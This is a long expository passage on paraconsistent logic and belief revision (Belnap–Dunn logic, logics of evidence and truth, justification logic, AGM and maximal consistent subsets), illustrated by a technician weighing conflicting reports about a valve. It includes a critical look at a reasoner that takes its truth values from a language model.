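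Dubois had earlier objected, in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values*, that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. His *Degrees of truth, Ill-Known sets and contradiction* argues that truth tables can't handle ignorance or contradiction at all. For example, someone who knows nothing about a fire still knows that there is one or there isn't. But a truth table's result depends only on the values of the two statements, which are both *neither*, and not on the fact that the second statement is the negation of the first.

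A defender can reply that "told true" was never meant to be a kind of truth. This answers the charge of confusion, but not the complaint that the tables don't record who said what.

### Whether recording the sources is enough

"The gauge indicates that the valve is shut" and "the colleague says that the valve is open" are consistent with each other. If the technician wrote her notes in this form, it seems she could reason about them with classical logic and would not need the four values.

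Ciucci and Dubois translate Belnap's four values into a logic that is classical except for one added expression, "some source says that *p*", and a few axioms for it. If some source says *p*, then some source says whatever *p* classically implies, and no source says a contradiction. Adjunction fails, as in Jaśkowski's discussive logic, so one source may say *p* and another not *p* without any source saying both. The value "told true", for example, becomes "some source says *p*, and no source says not *p*".

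Ciucci and Dubois then translate all of Belnap–Dunn logic in a way that preserves its valid inferences. The translation also clarifies the example of the shut valve and the wet pipe. Belnap's mark for that conjunction means that some source says the valve is shut and some source, possibly a different one, says the pipe is wet. Their logic can also express the stronger claim that a single source says both, which Belnap's cannot.

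The objection is therefore right about what one can write down. But the technician wants to know about the power, and her notes now record only what she has been told about it. If *r* comes from the panel and "not *r* or *e*" from the manual, she cannot infer *e*, just as she could not in Jaśkowski's logic.

Recording the sources postpones the problem until she starts to rely on them, because she then has to move from "the panel says that the pump is running" to "the pump is running". If she does this for every source, she is back to accepting *s* and not *s*, and in classical logic anything follows from that. If she does it only for undisputed reports, she needs a rule for what counts as undisputed and for what to do when a conflict emerges only after several steps of reasoning. Minimally inconsistent LP is one such rule, and Rescher and Manor's method of taking the largest consistent parts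 is another.

Another, practical reply is that people forget where they learned things, and merged databases often keep statements but lose their origins. When the origins survive, it would be foolish to discard them, because the technician can't use a single value of both to compare the reliability of the gauge and the colleague, or to check whether their errors are independent. She can keep the origins and also use a non-classical logic. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* describes programs that use rules from relevant logic and label each statement with the assumptions behind it, so that a user can find and remove the source of a contradiction.

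### Networks of computers

Belnap assumed that each source simply asserts or denies a statement. Yaroslav Shramko and Heinrich Wansing point out in *Some Useful 16-Valued Logics* (2005) that a source might be another of Belnap's computers, which can also answer "both" or "neither".

Suppose two control rooms each have such a computer and pass their answers to a central server. The first computer has input only from the gauge, so its answer for "the valve is shut" is "told true". The second has input from the gauge and the colleague, so its answer is "both". If the server merged these answers into a plain "both", nobody could tell that one of the rooms had no conflict. Shramko and Wansing therefore let the server's value be the set of answers it has received. Four possible answers form 2⁴ = 16 sets, counting the empty one, so the server needs 16 values.

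If the server reports to another computer, that one needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values, and so on up the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that with 16 values, having more truth and having less falsity become separate orderings, each with its own "and", "or" and "not". Whichever ordering one uses, and however many levels one adds, the valid inferences are still those of Belnap's four-valued logic.

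The extra values thus make the record more detailed without letting anyone infer more from it, so the technician still couldn't conclude that the power is on. The record is also still incomplete, because the server's value would be the same if the two rooms had swapped answers, or if ten rooms had answered "told true" and one had answered "both". It also doesn't show that both rooms were reading the same gauge. Anyone who thinks merging the answers loses too much has a reason to store the sources.

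### A language model as the source

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of a 2025 paper, presents a working reasoner of Belnap's kind that gets its information from a large language model. Such models hold a great deal of information but often contradict themselves. The reasoner uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, a relative of Belnap–Dunn logic that also tolerates contradictions.

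For each simple statement, the program sends the model two prompts, one to check whether it can verify the statement and the other to check whether it can refute it. The model must end its first answer with "verified" or "cannot verify", and its second with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The program repeats each prompt, takes the majority answer, and stores the resulting pair permanently so that the statement's value can't change during a proof. A statement that the model both verifies and refutes gets the value "both", and one that it can neither verify nor refute gets "neither". In one example, the model can neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, since people disagree about who discovered it.

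Allen and colleagues prove that plugging in a model this way leaves the logic's valid inferences unchanged. The proof doesn't show whether the model's answers are right, so they tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two collections, GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Half the pairs had correct answers. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of the same families. Newer models have since overtaken all six. For comparison, they also asked each model whether each answer was true or false.

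The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a model identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

| Questions | Models | Score with one prompt | Score with two prompts | Share given a definite verdict with two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
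| SimpleQA | smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

Two prompts score about 0.06 higher on average than one, but their score leaves out every item with the value both or neither, while the one-prompt score covers all 400. If the scores are treated as shares of correct verdicts, and the larger models had tossed a coin for the SimpleQA items they skipped, their overall score would be roughly 0.58 × 0.736 + 0.42 × 0.5, or about 0.64, slightly below the 0.657 they got with one prompt. The other three rows also end up slightly below their one-prompt scores. The gain therefore seems to come from skipping items, not from better judgment about them. Allen and colleagues also credit the improvement to abstaining on difficult cases, which they think is right in fields such as medicine, where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The two-prompt method used about twice as much text and took two and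 a half to three times as long.

The larger models gave the value "both" to about 30% of the items and "neither" to about 11%, while the smaller models gave them to about 30% and 20%. Results differed far more between model families than between model sizes. When the SimpleQA results were broken down by topic, the GPT models averaged 59% "both" and almost no "neither", while the Claude models averaged 19.6% "both" and 30.4% "neither". Allen and colleagues interpret "both" as a real contradiction in what a model has learned. But every family was given the same questions, so the large gap suggests that some models are more likely to answer "verified" or "refuted" when prompted to.

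This makes "both" mean something different from what it means for the valve, where two sources with good records disagree. Here one source has contradicted itself, as if the colleague had said yes when asked whether the valve was shut and yes again when asked whether it was open. His answers would be more a reason to stop relying on him than evenly balanced evidence about the valve.

For the reasoner's main demonstration, Allen and colleagues wrote 28 rules about medicines, some deliberately wrong, such as that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives that includes Valium) are not addictive. They added 200 facts about particular drugs. The program drew 712 conclusions and checked each against GPT-4o, whose answers contradicted 92 of them. These included all 25 conclusions that a particular opioid is not addictive and 11 that a particular beta-blocker is safe for people with asthma. Two conclusions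 got the value neither, including that aspirin is safe for the heart, on which the medical evidence is mixed. The 92 conflicts didn't spread to the other conclusions, although they would have in classical logic. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

The demonstration shows that the logic can contain conflicts on this scale, but any pharmacist would notice the planted errors. A subtly wrong rule would be a harder test, because the model might make the same mistake and the program would then record agreement. The conflicts also appear in the conclusions, not in the rules that produced them. All 25 conflicts about opioids come from one false rule, and somebody still has to trace them back to it and decide whether the rule or the model is wrong.

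## Logics of evidence: conflict in the evidence without conflict in the facts

In Belnap's logic, a mark for a statement means only that some source has asserted it, with or without a good reason. Carnielli and Rodrigues (2017), in *An epistemic approach to paraconsistency*, start instead from evidence, meaning reasons for believing or accepting a claim. They wanted a logic in which someone can accept both *p* and not *p* without holding that both are true. For that they needed a property weaker than truth that two contradictory claims can share, and they used having evidence, since there can be good evidence for a false claim. Two reliable doctors may give a patient incompatible diagnoses. Before Einstein, physicists had strong evidence for both classical mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, although the two conflicted.

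To "accept" a statement here therefore means only to record a reason to believe it. If the technician lists both *s* (the valve is shut) and not *s*, she records that she has a reason to think the valve is shut and a reason to think it is open, even though it has only one position.

### The Basic Logic of Evidence

Carnielli and Rodrigues say that a claim "holds" if there is evidence for it. This allows four possible situations, which match Belnap's four values.

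| The technician's evidence about the valve | *s* | not *s* |
|---|---|---|
| None | doesn't hold | doesn't hold |
| Only the gauge reading "shut" | holds | doesn't hold |
| Only the colleague reporting "open" | doesn't hold | holds |
| Both | holds | holds |

An inference is valid in their Basic Logic of Evidence, or BLE, if there can't be evidence for its premises without evidence for its conclusion. Carnielli and Rodrigues justify each rule by asking whether it passes this test. The main rules are:

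- Evidence for *p* and evidence for *q* together make up evidence for "*p* and *q*" (adjunction), and evidence for "*p* and *q*" contains evidence for each part.
- Evidence for *p* is evidence for "*p* or *q*".
- Evidence against *p* is evidence against "*p* and *q*". Evidence against "*p* or *q*" requires evidence against both parts.
- Evidence for *p* is evidence against not *p*, and the reverse.
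- There is evidence for "if *p* then *q*" when supposing that there is evidence for *p* leads to evidence for *q*. Evidence for the conditional and for *p* then gives evidence for *q*.
- Evidence against "if *p* then *q*" consists of evidence for *p* and evidence against *q*.

Belnap's logic already has all of this except the conditional. If the technician rewrites her two disjunctions with the new conditional, she can derive both *d* (the pipe is dry) and *e* (the power is on), as she could if such a conditional were added to Belnap's logic. Read as a statement about evidence, *d* is correct, because the gauge reading gives her some reason to think the pipe is dry.

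BLE lacks explosion and the law of excluded middle ("*p* or not *p*"), because evidence can conflict or be missing. It also lacks the rule that infers not *p* when *p* leads to a contradiction. The technician has evidence for both *s* and not *s*, so by the rule for conditionals she has evidence for "if the pump is running, the valve is shut" and for "if the pump is running, the valve is not shut". If BLE had the missing rule, these two conditionals would give her evidence that the pump isn't running, although nobody has reported that it isn't.

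Carnielli and Rodrigues also prove that if there is evidence both for and against a compound statement, there is evidence both for and against at least one of the simple statements in it. A technician who finds a conflict over a complicated claim about the plant therefore knows that it comes from a simpler claim, such as one about the position of a valve.

### Marking a claim as settled

If the technician keeps her conditionals as disjunctions, she can't infer *e* in BLE, just as she couldn't in Belnap's logic, because there could be unreported evidence against *r* (the pump is running). Carnielli and Rodrigues therefore extend BLE to the Logic of Evidence and Truth, LETJ, by adding an operator, ○. Informally, ○*r* means that someone has conclusively settled whether *r* is true, without specifying the answer. "○*r* and *r*" means that *r* is true, and "○*r* and not *r*" means that it is false.

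Two rules govern the operator ○. Anything follows from ○*p*, *p* and not *p* together. And if a conclusion follows from *p* and also from not *p*, then it follows from ○*p* alone. For marked claims, the first rule restores explosion and the second restores excluded middle. LETJ is therefore one of the logics of formal inconsistency. *On formal aspects of the epistemic approach to paraconsistency* (Carnielli, Coniglio and Rodrigues) includes in this family many of the systems developed by da Costa's successors in Brazil.

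Suppose the technician marks *r* as settled. She can now derive *e*:

1. *r* (from her list)
2. ○*r* (her mark)
3. not *r* or *e* (from her list)
4. Suppose not *r*. This contradicts line 1, and *r* is marked, so anything follows, including *e*.
5. Suppose *e*. Then *e*.
6. Either way, *e*.

She can't derive *d* (the pipe is dry) by the same route, because *s* has no mark. There could be evidence for *s*, for not *s*, for *r* and for *e*, but none against *r* or for *d*. Every entry on her list would then hold, and so would ○*r*, but *d* would not.

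| Does the list imply it? | BLE | LETJ, *r* marked | LETJ, *r* and *s* marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is shut | yes | yes | yes |
| The valve is not shut | yes | yes | yes |
| The pump is not running | no | no | yes |
| The power is on | no | yes | yes |
| The pipe is dry | no | no | yes |
| The plant is on fire | no | no | yes |

The last column shows why she mustn't mark *s* yet. Carnielli and Rodrigues say that settling a claim cancels any evidence against it, but no rule of LETJ deletes anything, so she has to strike out one of the two reports before adding the mark.

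She also has to decide for herself what to mark. Carnielli and Rodrigues prove that LETJ never yields a statement of the form ○*p* unless the user marks at least one statement. They intended this, because they think logic should not decide what counts as conclusive evidence, which differs between a physicist and an archaeologist.

However, *r* may not qualify. Nobody has disputed that the pump is running, but that doesn't settle it, and one light on a control panel is hardly conclusive evidence. Arenhart (2020), in *The evidence approach to paraconsistency versus the paraconsistent approach to evidence*, objects that hardly anything outside mathematics would qualify, and perhaps not all of mathematics. Physicists expect a better theory to replace relativity one day, so their evidence for relativity isn't conclusive, and on this approach they shouldn't use classical logic to reason about it.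 Arenhart thinks people instead assume that claims are consistent and isolate the few that turn out not to be. Minimally inconsistent LP and Batens's adaptive logics work that way, and they let the technician infer *e* without certifying anything. She could mark *r* as a working assumption, but if someone then reported that the pump had stopped, her list would imply everything until she removed the mark or one of the reports.

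Bezerra (2024) makes a narrower objection in *Paraconsistency, Evidence and Semantic Incompleteness*. If the technician marks both *r* and *e*, it doesn't follow in LETJ that "*r* and *e*" is settled, so she has to add that mark herself. Yet conclusive evidence about each part seems to settle the whole. (LETJ rightly blocks the reverse inference, from a settled conjunction to settled parts. If it's settled that the pump isn't running, it's settled that "the pump is running and the valve is shut" is false, even if the valve remains in dispute.) The missing mark makes little practical difference, because Carnielli and Rodrigues prove that a statement built only from marked statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if" obeys classical logic even when it has no mark itself. Bezerra knows this, but he thinks a logic of conclusive evidence should also determine when a compound claim counts as settled.

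### Evidence that adds up to more than 1

BLE treats a rumour and a calibrated gauge alike, since each counts as some evidence. Carnielli and Rodrigues, with Juliana Bueno-Soler, later assigned evidence a degree between 0 and 1. The degrees of *p* and not *p* need not sum to 1, as they must in ordinary probability. A sum below 1 means that evidence is missing, and a sum above 1 means that it conflicts. Formulas with the operator ○ get degrees too, and if ○*p* has degree 1, the ordinary rules of probability apply to *p*.

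Suppose the technician gives *s* a degree of 0.95 because of the gauge, and not *s* a degree of 0.95 because of her colleague. Her degrees sum to 1.9, while those of a stranger who has consulted nobody sum to 0. The sums distinguish the two cases, whereas ordinary probability assigned 0.5 to "shut" in both.

They also have an awkward consequence. If degrees for "and" and "or" are related as in ordinary probability, then

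degree of "*s* and not *s*" = 0.95 + 0.95 − degree of "*s* or not *s*",

and since no degree exceeds 1, the explicit contradiction gets at least 0.9. The technician would have nearly as much evidence that the valve is both shut and not shut as she has that it is shut. Whatever such a number measures, it isn't how likely the claim is to be true.

Arenhart doesn't think the degrees help. Like Lo Guercio and Szmuc, he thinks people should follow the stronger side or, if the sides are equal, suspend judgment. He also objects that, in the version with degrees, a conditional and its first part no longer imply the second part unless there is conclusive evidence. That version builds on Belnap–Dunn logic, which has no conditional of its own, so the technician again can't infer anything about the power from the running pump.

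### The same evidence for a contradiction and against it

Lo Guercio and Szmuc also argue that BLE has an unwelcome consequence for rational acceptance. Let *g* be the gauge reading, *c* the colleague's report, and *g* + *c* the two together. Their argument is as follows.

1. *g* supports *s*, and *c* supports not *s*.
2. So *g* + *c* supports "*s* and not *s*", by adjunction.
3. *g* supports *s*, so it counts against not *s*. Evidence against one part of a conjunction is evidence against the whole, so *g* supports "not both *s* and not *s*".
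4. *c* counts against *s*, so it also supports "not both *s* and not *s*".
5. Two pieces of evidence that each support a claim also support it together.
6. So *g* + *c* supports "not both *s* and not *s*".

By lines 2 and 6, the same body of evidence supports both a statement and its negation. Lo Guercio and Szmuc then assume that it is rational to accept whatever one's evidence supports, which they call evidentialism. The technician could therefore rationally accept either the contradiction or its negation. This is extreme permissivism, which Lo Guercio and Szmuc reject as arbitrary.

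Lo Guercio and Szmuc do not infer that *g* + *c* supports *s* and also supports not *s* from the fact that it supports "*s* and not *s*". That inference would shorten the argument, but they avoid it because BLE guarantees only that some part of *g* + *c* supports *s* and some part, possibly a different one, supports not *s*.

Line 5 looks plausible, but their defence of it is mistaken. They say that without it, new evidence in favour of a claim could force someone to become less confident of the claim, which would be irrational. But this can happen to a rational person. Suppose the plant has two drain valves, each open 10% of the time, independently of the other. The probability that exactly one is open is 0.18. If the technician learns that the first is open, the probability rises to 0.9, and it would also rise to 0.9 if she learned instead that the second is open. If she learns both, it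 falls to 0, so two pieces of evidence that each support the claim can together refute it.

A defender of BLE can't use this example to block the argument. Lo Guercio and Szmuc also derive line 6 using adjunction in place of line 5. If *g* and *c* each support a claim, then by adjunction *g* + *c* supports that claim conjoined with itself, which is equivalent to the claim. So the drain valves are as much a counterexample to adjunction as to line 5, at least if "supports" describes what the combined evidence shows. Line 6 is also true whether or not line 5 holds, because the technician can be certain that the valve isn't both shut and not shut, so the doubtful step is line 2.

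Carnielli and Rodrigues keep line 2 and reject evidentialism. In *On Barrio, Lo Guercio, and Szmuc on Logics of Evidence and Truth* (2022), they reply that even if there is evidence for a claim, it may not be rational to accept it. They had already written in 2017 that their logic isn't about anyone's attitudes, and that a person can know of evidence for a claim without believing it. Lo Guercio and Szmuc's different reading is partly understandable, because Carnielli and Rodrigues define evidence as reasons for believing or accepting and speak throughout of accepting contradictions.

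The reply does block the derivation of extreme permissivism. It also means that BLE does not support the view that the technician may believe both her sources. On this reading, she can use the logic to work out what she has some evidence for, but she needs another way to decide what to believe.

### Whether evidence obeys adjunction

Carnielli and Rodrigues defend adjunction with an example of two documents, one evidence for *p* and the other evidence for not *p*. If someone puts both into a folder, the folder contains evidence for "*p* and not *p*". They add that such a folder shows only that something is wrong and that more investigation is needed.

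Arenhart answers with cases in which combining the evidence doesn't give evidence for the combined claim. A cylinder looks like a rectangle from the side and like a circle from the end. Each view is evidence about its shape, but even together they aren't evidence that it is both a rectangle and a circle. In the double-slit experiment in quantum physics, there is evidence that something is a particle when one slit is open and that it is a wave when both slits are open, but he says physicists have no evidence that it is both a particle and a wave. Similarly, having all the evidence in one file wouldn't justify a detective in concluding that a suspect was both guilty and not guilty.

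The cylinder is the most useful of these because someone who has seen both views has good evidence for a third claim, that the object is a cylinder, which implies that the first two claims are both false. Likewise, when the technician combines the reading and the report, they most clearly support a conclusion found in neither, that one of the two is wrong.

Bezerra agrees, using the example of a pyramid. He argues that having evidence for *p* and evidence for *q* doesn't guarantee a further piece of evidence for both at once. Mathematical proofs do combine in this way, since a proof of *p* followed by a proof of *q* is a proof of "*p* and *q*". But evidence can mislead, so it can support both *p* and not *p*, while a consistent theory never contains proofs of both. He suggests allowing adjunction only for claims marked as settled.

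The technician's derivation of *e* would still work after this change, because it doesn't use adjunction. But other rules in BLE also combine evidence. The rule for evidence against "*p* or *q*" requires evidence against each part, and the two pieces can come from different sources. Her colleague's report is evidence against *s*, and the gauge reading is evidence against not *s*, so together they count as evidence against "the valve is shut or not shut". That is no better than evidence for an explicit contradiction. Bezerra's restriction would have to cover this rule too, and the one for denying a conditional.

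Arenhart's more basic objection is that evidence for a claim is evidence that it is true. Carnielli and Rodrigues hold that no contradiction is ever true, so nothing could be evidence for one. He concludes that only a dialetheist can consistently say that there is evidence for a contradiction, which is awkward for a logic designed as an alternative to dialetheism. He makes the same point about excluded middle. A palaeontologist often can't tell from a fossil whether a dinosaur was male, but she knows that it was male or it wasn't. In BLE she can't conclude even that, because she has no evidence for either half.

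She could recover it in LETJ by marking "the dinosaur was male" as settled, but nobody has settled it. At one point Carnielli and Rodrigues explain the mark more loosely, as meaning that the truth *has been or may be* conclusively established. That reading would help with a fossil that might still reveal the dinosaur's sex. But it would also let the technician mark *s*, since she could open the pipe and look, and her list would then imply that the plant is on fire.

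Arenhart seems right about evidence in the ordinary sense, where evidence for a claim makes it more likely to be true. No reading or report can raise the probability that the valve is both shut and not shut above 0. Carnielli and Rodrigues could keep their rules by taking "evidence for *p* and *q*" to mean only that the folder contains evidence for each. Adjunction would then be correct by definition, but evidence for a conjunction would no longer be a reason to believe it.

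### Other readings of the same rules

Carnielli and Rodrigues describe LETJ as opposed to dialetheism, but Barrio (2018) argues that the system itself is neutral. As Bezerra reports the argument, formal rules have no built-in philosophical interpretation. The rules of LETJ still make sense if a dialetheist takes *p* to mean that *p* is true, and ○*p* to mean that *p* is not both true and false. LETJ would even solve a problem for her, because she could use "○*p* and *p*" to say that *p* is true and not also false.

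BLE also has an earlier reading, in terms of proof and refutation. It is the same logic as N4, which goes back to David Nelson's work on constructive mathematics. Nelson wanted a refutation of "*p* and *q*" to consist of a refutation of *p* or a refutation of *q*, much as a constructive proof of "*p* or *q*" consists of a proof of one of them.

Carnielli and Rodrigues prove that a true contradiction would make everything follow in LETJ. This result counts against dialetheism only if a true contradiction is written with the mark ○, as they write it, because marked contradictions explode. A dialetheist would write it without the mark. Carnielli and Rodrigues had conceded in 2017 that a dialetheist could adopt the system on her own terms, and in 2022 they answered Barrio that the system *together with* the evidence reading excludes true contradictions. That is a fair reply, but it means that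 the reading alone excludes them.

Arenhart adds that evidence can't explain what paraconsistent logics in general are about, since some of them, such as da Costa's systems, keep excluded middle, which the evidence reading has to give up. Arenhart thinks Carnielli and Rodrigues conflate two projects: interpreting paraconsistent logic in terms of evidence, and describing reasoning about evidence with a paraconsistent logic. Only the second is relevant to the valve example. The technician doesn't need a logic to know that the valve has one position, and she can use BLE to keep track of conflicting evidence regardless of how a dialetheist uses BLE.

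### Giving each reason a name

Justification logics attach a name to each reason, so that a formula shows which evidence supports a claim, and not only that some evidence does. Instead of *s*, the technician writes *g*: *s*, meaning that the gauge reading is a reason to believe that the valve is shut. For the colleague's report, she writes *c*: not *s*. If one reason supports "if *p* then *q*" and another supports *p*, she can combine their names to name a reason for *q*. Suppose the operating manual, *m*, supports "if the pump is running, the power is on", and the panel, *l*, supports "the pump is running". Then *m*·*l* is a reason to believe that the power is on, and its name shows that it doesn't depend on the gauge or the colleague.

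Naming the reasons doesn't by itself prevent explosion. In classical logic, "if *s*, then if not *s*, then the plant is on fire" is a law, and justification logics normally provide a reason, say *a*, for every basic law. Combining *a* with *g* and then with *c* gives (*a*·*g*)·*c*, a reason to believe the plant is on fire. Che-Ping Su's paraconsistent justification logic attaches explicit reasons to claims but blocks explosion, so the reading and the report don't together give a reason to believe every claim.

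The logician Melvin Fitting connected BLE itself with this approach. He first translated it into a modal logic with an operator meaning "there is evidence that". In the modal logic usually used for proof, whatever has been proved is true. Fitting dropped that principle because evidence can mislead. He required instead that if there is evidence that a claim has evidence, then the claim has evidence. Carnielli and colleagues report that he also gave BLE an explicit version, in which named reasons replace "there is evidence that".

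Named reasons let the technician trace a conclusion to its sources. Suppose she learns that her colleague was looking at a valve on the neighbouring line, which undercuts his report. In BLE, not *s* holds with no record of where it came from. With named reasons, she can find every conclusion whose reason contains *c* and stop relying on it. A reason for "the valve is shut and not shut" would contain both *g* and *c*, so its name would show that it combines two sources that disagree. She would still need the gauge's calibration record and her colleague's past reports to judge how reliable each source is.

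## Changing beliefs that are already inconsistent

With named reasons, the technician can see which of her conclusions depend on the gauge, but she still needs a method for changing her beliefs when she learns something new. The standard theory of belief change is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (who also devised the preface example), who introduced it in a 1985 paper.

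### The standard theory

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, which contains every statement that its members classically imply. Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro (2017), in *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change*, describe its three operations:

- Expansion adds a claim, along with whatever follows from it and the old beliefs.
- Contraction removes a claim without adding its negation.
- Revision adds a claim and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

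Rebutting and undercutting defeaters call for different operations. A strong enough report that the valve is open calls for revision, because it supports the opposite of what the technician believed. Discovering that the gauge is faulty calls for contraction, because it removes her reason to believe *s* (the valve is shut) without giving her a reason to believe not *s*.

Expansion requires only logic, but contraction also requires a choice. Suppose that before her colleague speaks, the technician wants to stop believing *d* (the pipe is dry). Deleting *d* isn't enough, because *s* and "not *s* or *d*" together imply it. She has to give up one of those as well, and logic doesn't say which. AGM handles this in three steps:

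1. Find the largest parts of the belief set that don't imply the unwanted claim.
2. Select one or more of these parts, preferring those that contain the beliefs she values most.
3. Keep only the beliefs that all the selected parts share.

The preferences used in step 2 have to come from outside the logic, as Gärdenfors himself noted.

### Why it fails for inconsistent beliefs

If the technician believes *s* and adds not *s* by expansion, explosion puts every statement into her belief set. There is therefore only one inconsistent belief set, and she can't tell from it that her sources disagreed about the valve and agreed about everything else. She can't repair it by contraction, because some of the largest parts that don't imply *s* include the statement that the plant is on fire, and others include the statement that the pump has stopped.

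AGM is designed to keep people from holding inconsistent beliefs, so it is little help to someone who already does. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022), in *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP*, expect inconsistent beliefs to be normal for anyone who collects information from many sources. They also point out a strange consequence of the AGM rule that revising by a consistent claim must give a consistent result. Suppose the technician believes both *s* and not *s* and then learns that the pump has stopped. AGM requires her to resolve her conflict about the valve, even though the news had nothing to do with the valve.

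She can avoid the problem by changing her belief base, the list of what she has accepted, rather than her belief set, which contains everything the list implies. The list still has separate entries even when it is inconsistent. Alternatively, she can keep the belief set and draw its consequences with a paraconsistent logic.

### Removing the old belief first or last

In AGM, revising by a claim *p* means first removing not *p* (contraction) and then adding *p* (expansion). The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed reversing these steps for belief bases. He called the usual order internal revision and the reverse order external revision.

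internal revision: (beliefs − not *p*) + *p*

external revision: (beliefs + *p*) − not *p*

The technician's base at first has four entries: *s*, *r* (the pump is running), "not *s* or *d*" and "not *r* or *e*" (if the pump is running, the power is on). She therefore believes that the pipe is dry and the power is on. Then her colleague reports that the valve is open.

In internal revision she removes *s*, briefly has no view about the valve, and then adds not *s*. She still believes that the power is on, but no longer believes that the pipe is dry. But she has sided with her colleague only because he spoke second. If she had talked to him first and read the gauge afterwards, the same procedure would have led her, on the same evidence, to believe that the valve is shut.

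In external revision she adds not *s* first, which gives her the inconsistent base of five entries. By definition she then removes *s* immediately, but she can also wait before taking that second step. Suppose a maintenance engineer then finds that the gauge is stuck at "shut". This undercuts the reading, so she removes *s*. She ends up with the same four entries as in internal revision, but now she has a reason for preferring her colleague's report.

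The engineer might instead have found the gauge working, and the colleague might have admitted to looking at a valve on the neighbouring line. External revision always keeps the new belief, so it doesn't fit this outcome. In Hansson's semi-revision, the technician adds the new belief and then removes whatever she must to restore consistency, which may be the new belief itself. Here she would remove not *s* and go back to trusting the gauge. If she had used internal revision when her colleague spoke, she would already have removed *s* and would have to remember the reading or take it again.

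If she carries out semi-revision before the engineer arrives, she can restore consistency equally well by dropping *s* or by dropping not *s*. If she selects both options and keeps only the entries that remain under each, she is left with *r* and the two conditionals. She then has no view about the valve or the pipe, but still believes that the power is on. This is the suspension of judgment that Pollock recommends.

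### Belief sets in a paraconsistent logic

Testa and colleagues extend external revision and semi-revision to belief sets. They use logics that add a second, weaker "not" to classical logic. For this "not", "*p* or not *p*" still holds but explosion fails. If the technician uses the weaker "not", her belief set can contain *s* and not *s* without containing every sentence, so she can remove one of them.

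They require "*p* or not *p*" because it guarantees that external revision keeps the new belief. To see why, take any part of her beliefs that doesn't imply *s*, and suppose that adding not *s* would make it do so. The part would then already imply "if not *s*, then *s*". Together with "*s* or not *s*", this implies *s*, which contradicts the assumption. So adding not *s* never brings *s* back, and every largest part without *s* includes not *s*. (This treats a double negation as equivalent to the original claim, which some of these logics don't do.)

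Under one of their postulates for external revision, revising by a belief that someone has already added gives the same result as revising by it at once. The technician can therefore wait for the engineer without affecting her final beliefs, provided she would make the same selection. But Testa and colleagues recognise a trade-off, since internal revision may give up a belief unnecessarily, while external revision involves a temporary contradiction that some people would want to avoid.

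Priest asked why someone who can tolerate inconsistent beliefs should ever reject anything, instead of just adding each new belief to the old ones. Koji Tanaka then found that, in one construction of revision for da Costa's logics, revising by a claim usually just means adding it. Testa and colleagues show that this depends on the construction. In their system, someone who believes not *p* and revises by *p* gives up not *p*. They also define a version that removes only enough old beliefs to prevent explosion, which can leave both *p* and not *p* in place. So the logic permits either policy, and the technician removes one of the two reports because the valve has only one position.

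Belief sets have a serious drawback that belief bases don't. Since the technician believes *s*, her belief set also contains "if the pump is running, the valve is shut", which follows from *s* alone. That conditional and *r* together imply *s*, so to stop believing *s* she must give up one of them. Logically, the two options are equally good. If she selects all the largest parts that don't imply *s*, she loses her belief that the pump is running. She keeps that belief only if she selects the right parts. Her belief base doesn't contain the conditional, because nobody told it to her, so *r* is not at risk there.

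In a second system in the same paper, contraction can't remove claims marked ○ as settled, so *r* stays if the technician has marked it.

### Reasoning from the largest consistent parts

The technician can also leave all five entries on her list, in classical logic, and change how she draws conclusions from it. She finds the largest parts of the list that are consistent and believes only what follows from every one of them. Her list has two such parts:

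- *s*, *r*, "not *s* or *d*", "not *r* or *e*"
- not *s*, *r*, "not *s* or *d*", "not *r* or *e*"

| Does it follow? | From the part with *s* | From the part with not *s* | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is shut | yes | no | no |
| The valve is not shut | no | yes | no |
| The pump is running | yes | yes | yes |
| The power is on | yes | yes | yes |
| The pipe is dry | yes | no | no |

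Rescher and Manor's rule accepted whatever follows from at least one part, so it accepted *d*, *s* and not *s*. Requiring agreement between the parts gives a more sensible guide to belief. Here it gives the same result as semi-revision with a tie, but the two methods can differ. Suppose the gauge's display reads "valve shut, alarm off", the colleague says "the valve is open and the alarm is off", and the technician enters each report as a single statement. Semi-revision with a tie drops both entries, so she loses the information that the alarm is off, even though her sources agree on it. Requiring agreement between the parts keeps that information, because each consistent part still implies it.

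However, the result depends on how she writes her list. If her colleague was also her source for the pump, and she wrote his report as one entry, "the valve is open and the pump is running", the part that leaves out his report no longer contains *r*. She would then lose her belief that the power is on, which she would have kept by writing two entries. Two entries are right if a mistake about the valve is no sign that he is wrong about the pump. One entry is better if a single mistake could make him wrong about both, for example if he may have been in the wrong building.

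### Ranking statements by reliability

Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, a reworded version of a 1992 paper, adds a ranking to this method. The user says which statements are more reliable than which others, and may leave some pairs unranked. The procedure is then:

1. Arrange all the statements in a single order, from most to least reliable, that respects the user's ranking.
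2. Go down the order and accept each statement that is consistent with those already accepted. Skip the rest.
3. Repeat this for every other order that respects the ranking.
4. Believe whatever follows from the accepted statements in every case.

The table above applies if the technician ranks nothing. If she ranks her colleague's report above the gauge reading, she always reaches not *s* first and skips *s*, so she believes the valve is open.

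Even a partial ranking can support some conclusions. Suppose the plant has two disputed valves. The technician can't rank the conflicting reports about either one, but she considers "valve 1 is shut" less reliable than "valve 2 is open", and "valve 2 is shut" less reliable than "valve 1 is open". She can then conclude that the valves aren't both shut. To accept "valve 1 is shut", she would have to rank it above "valve 1 is open". The order from most to least reliable would then be "valve 2 is open", "valve 1 is shut", "valve 1 is open", "valve 2 is shut", so she would accept that valve 2 is open.

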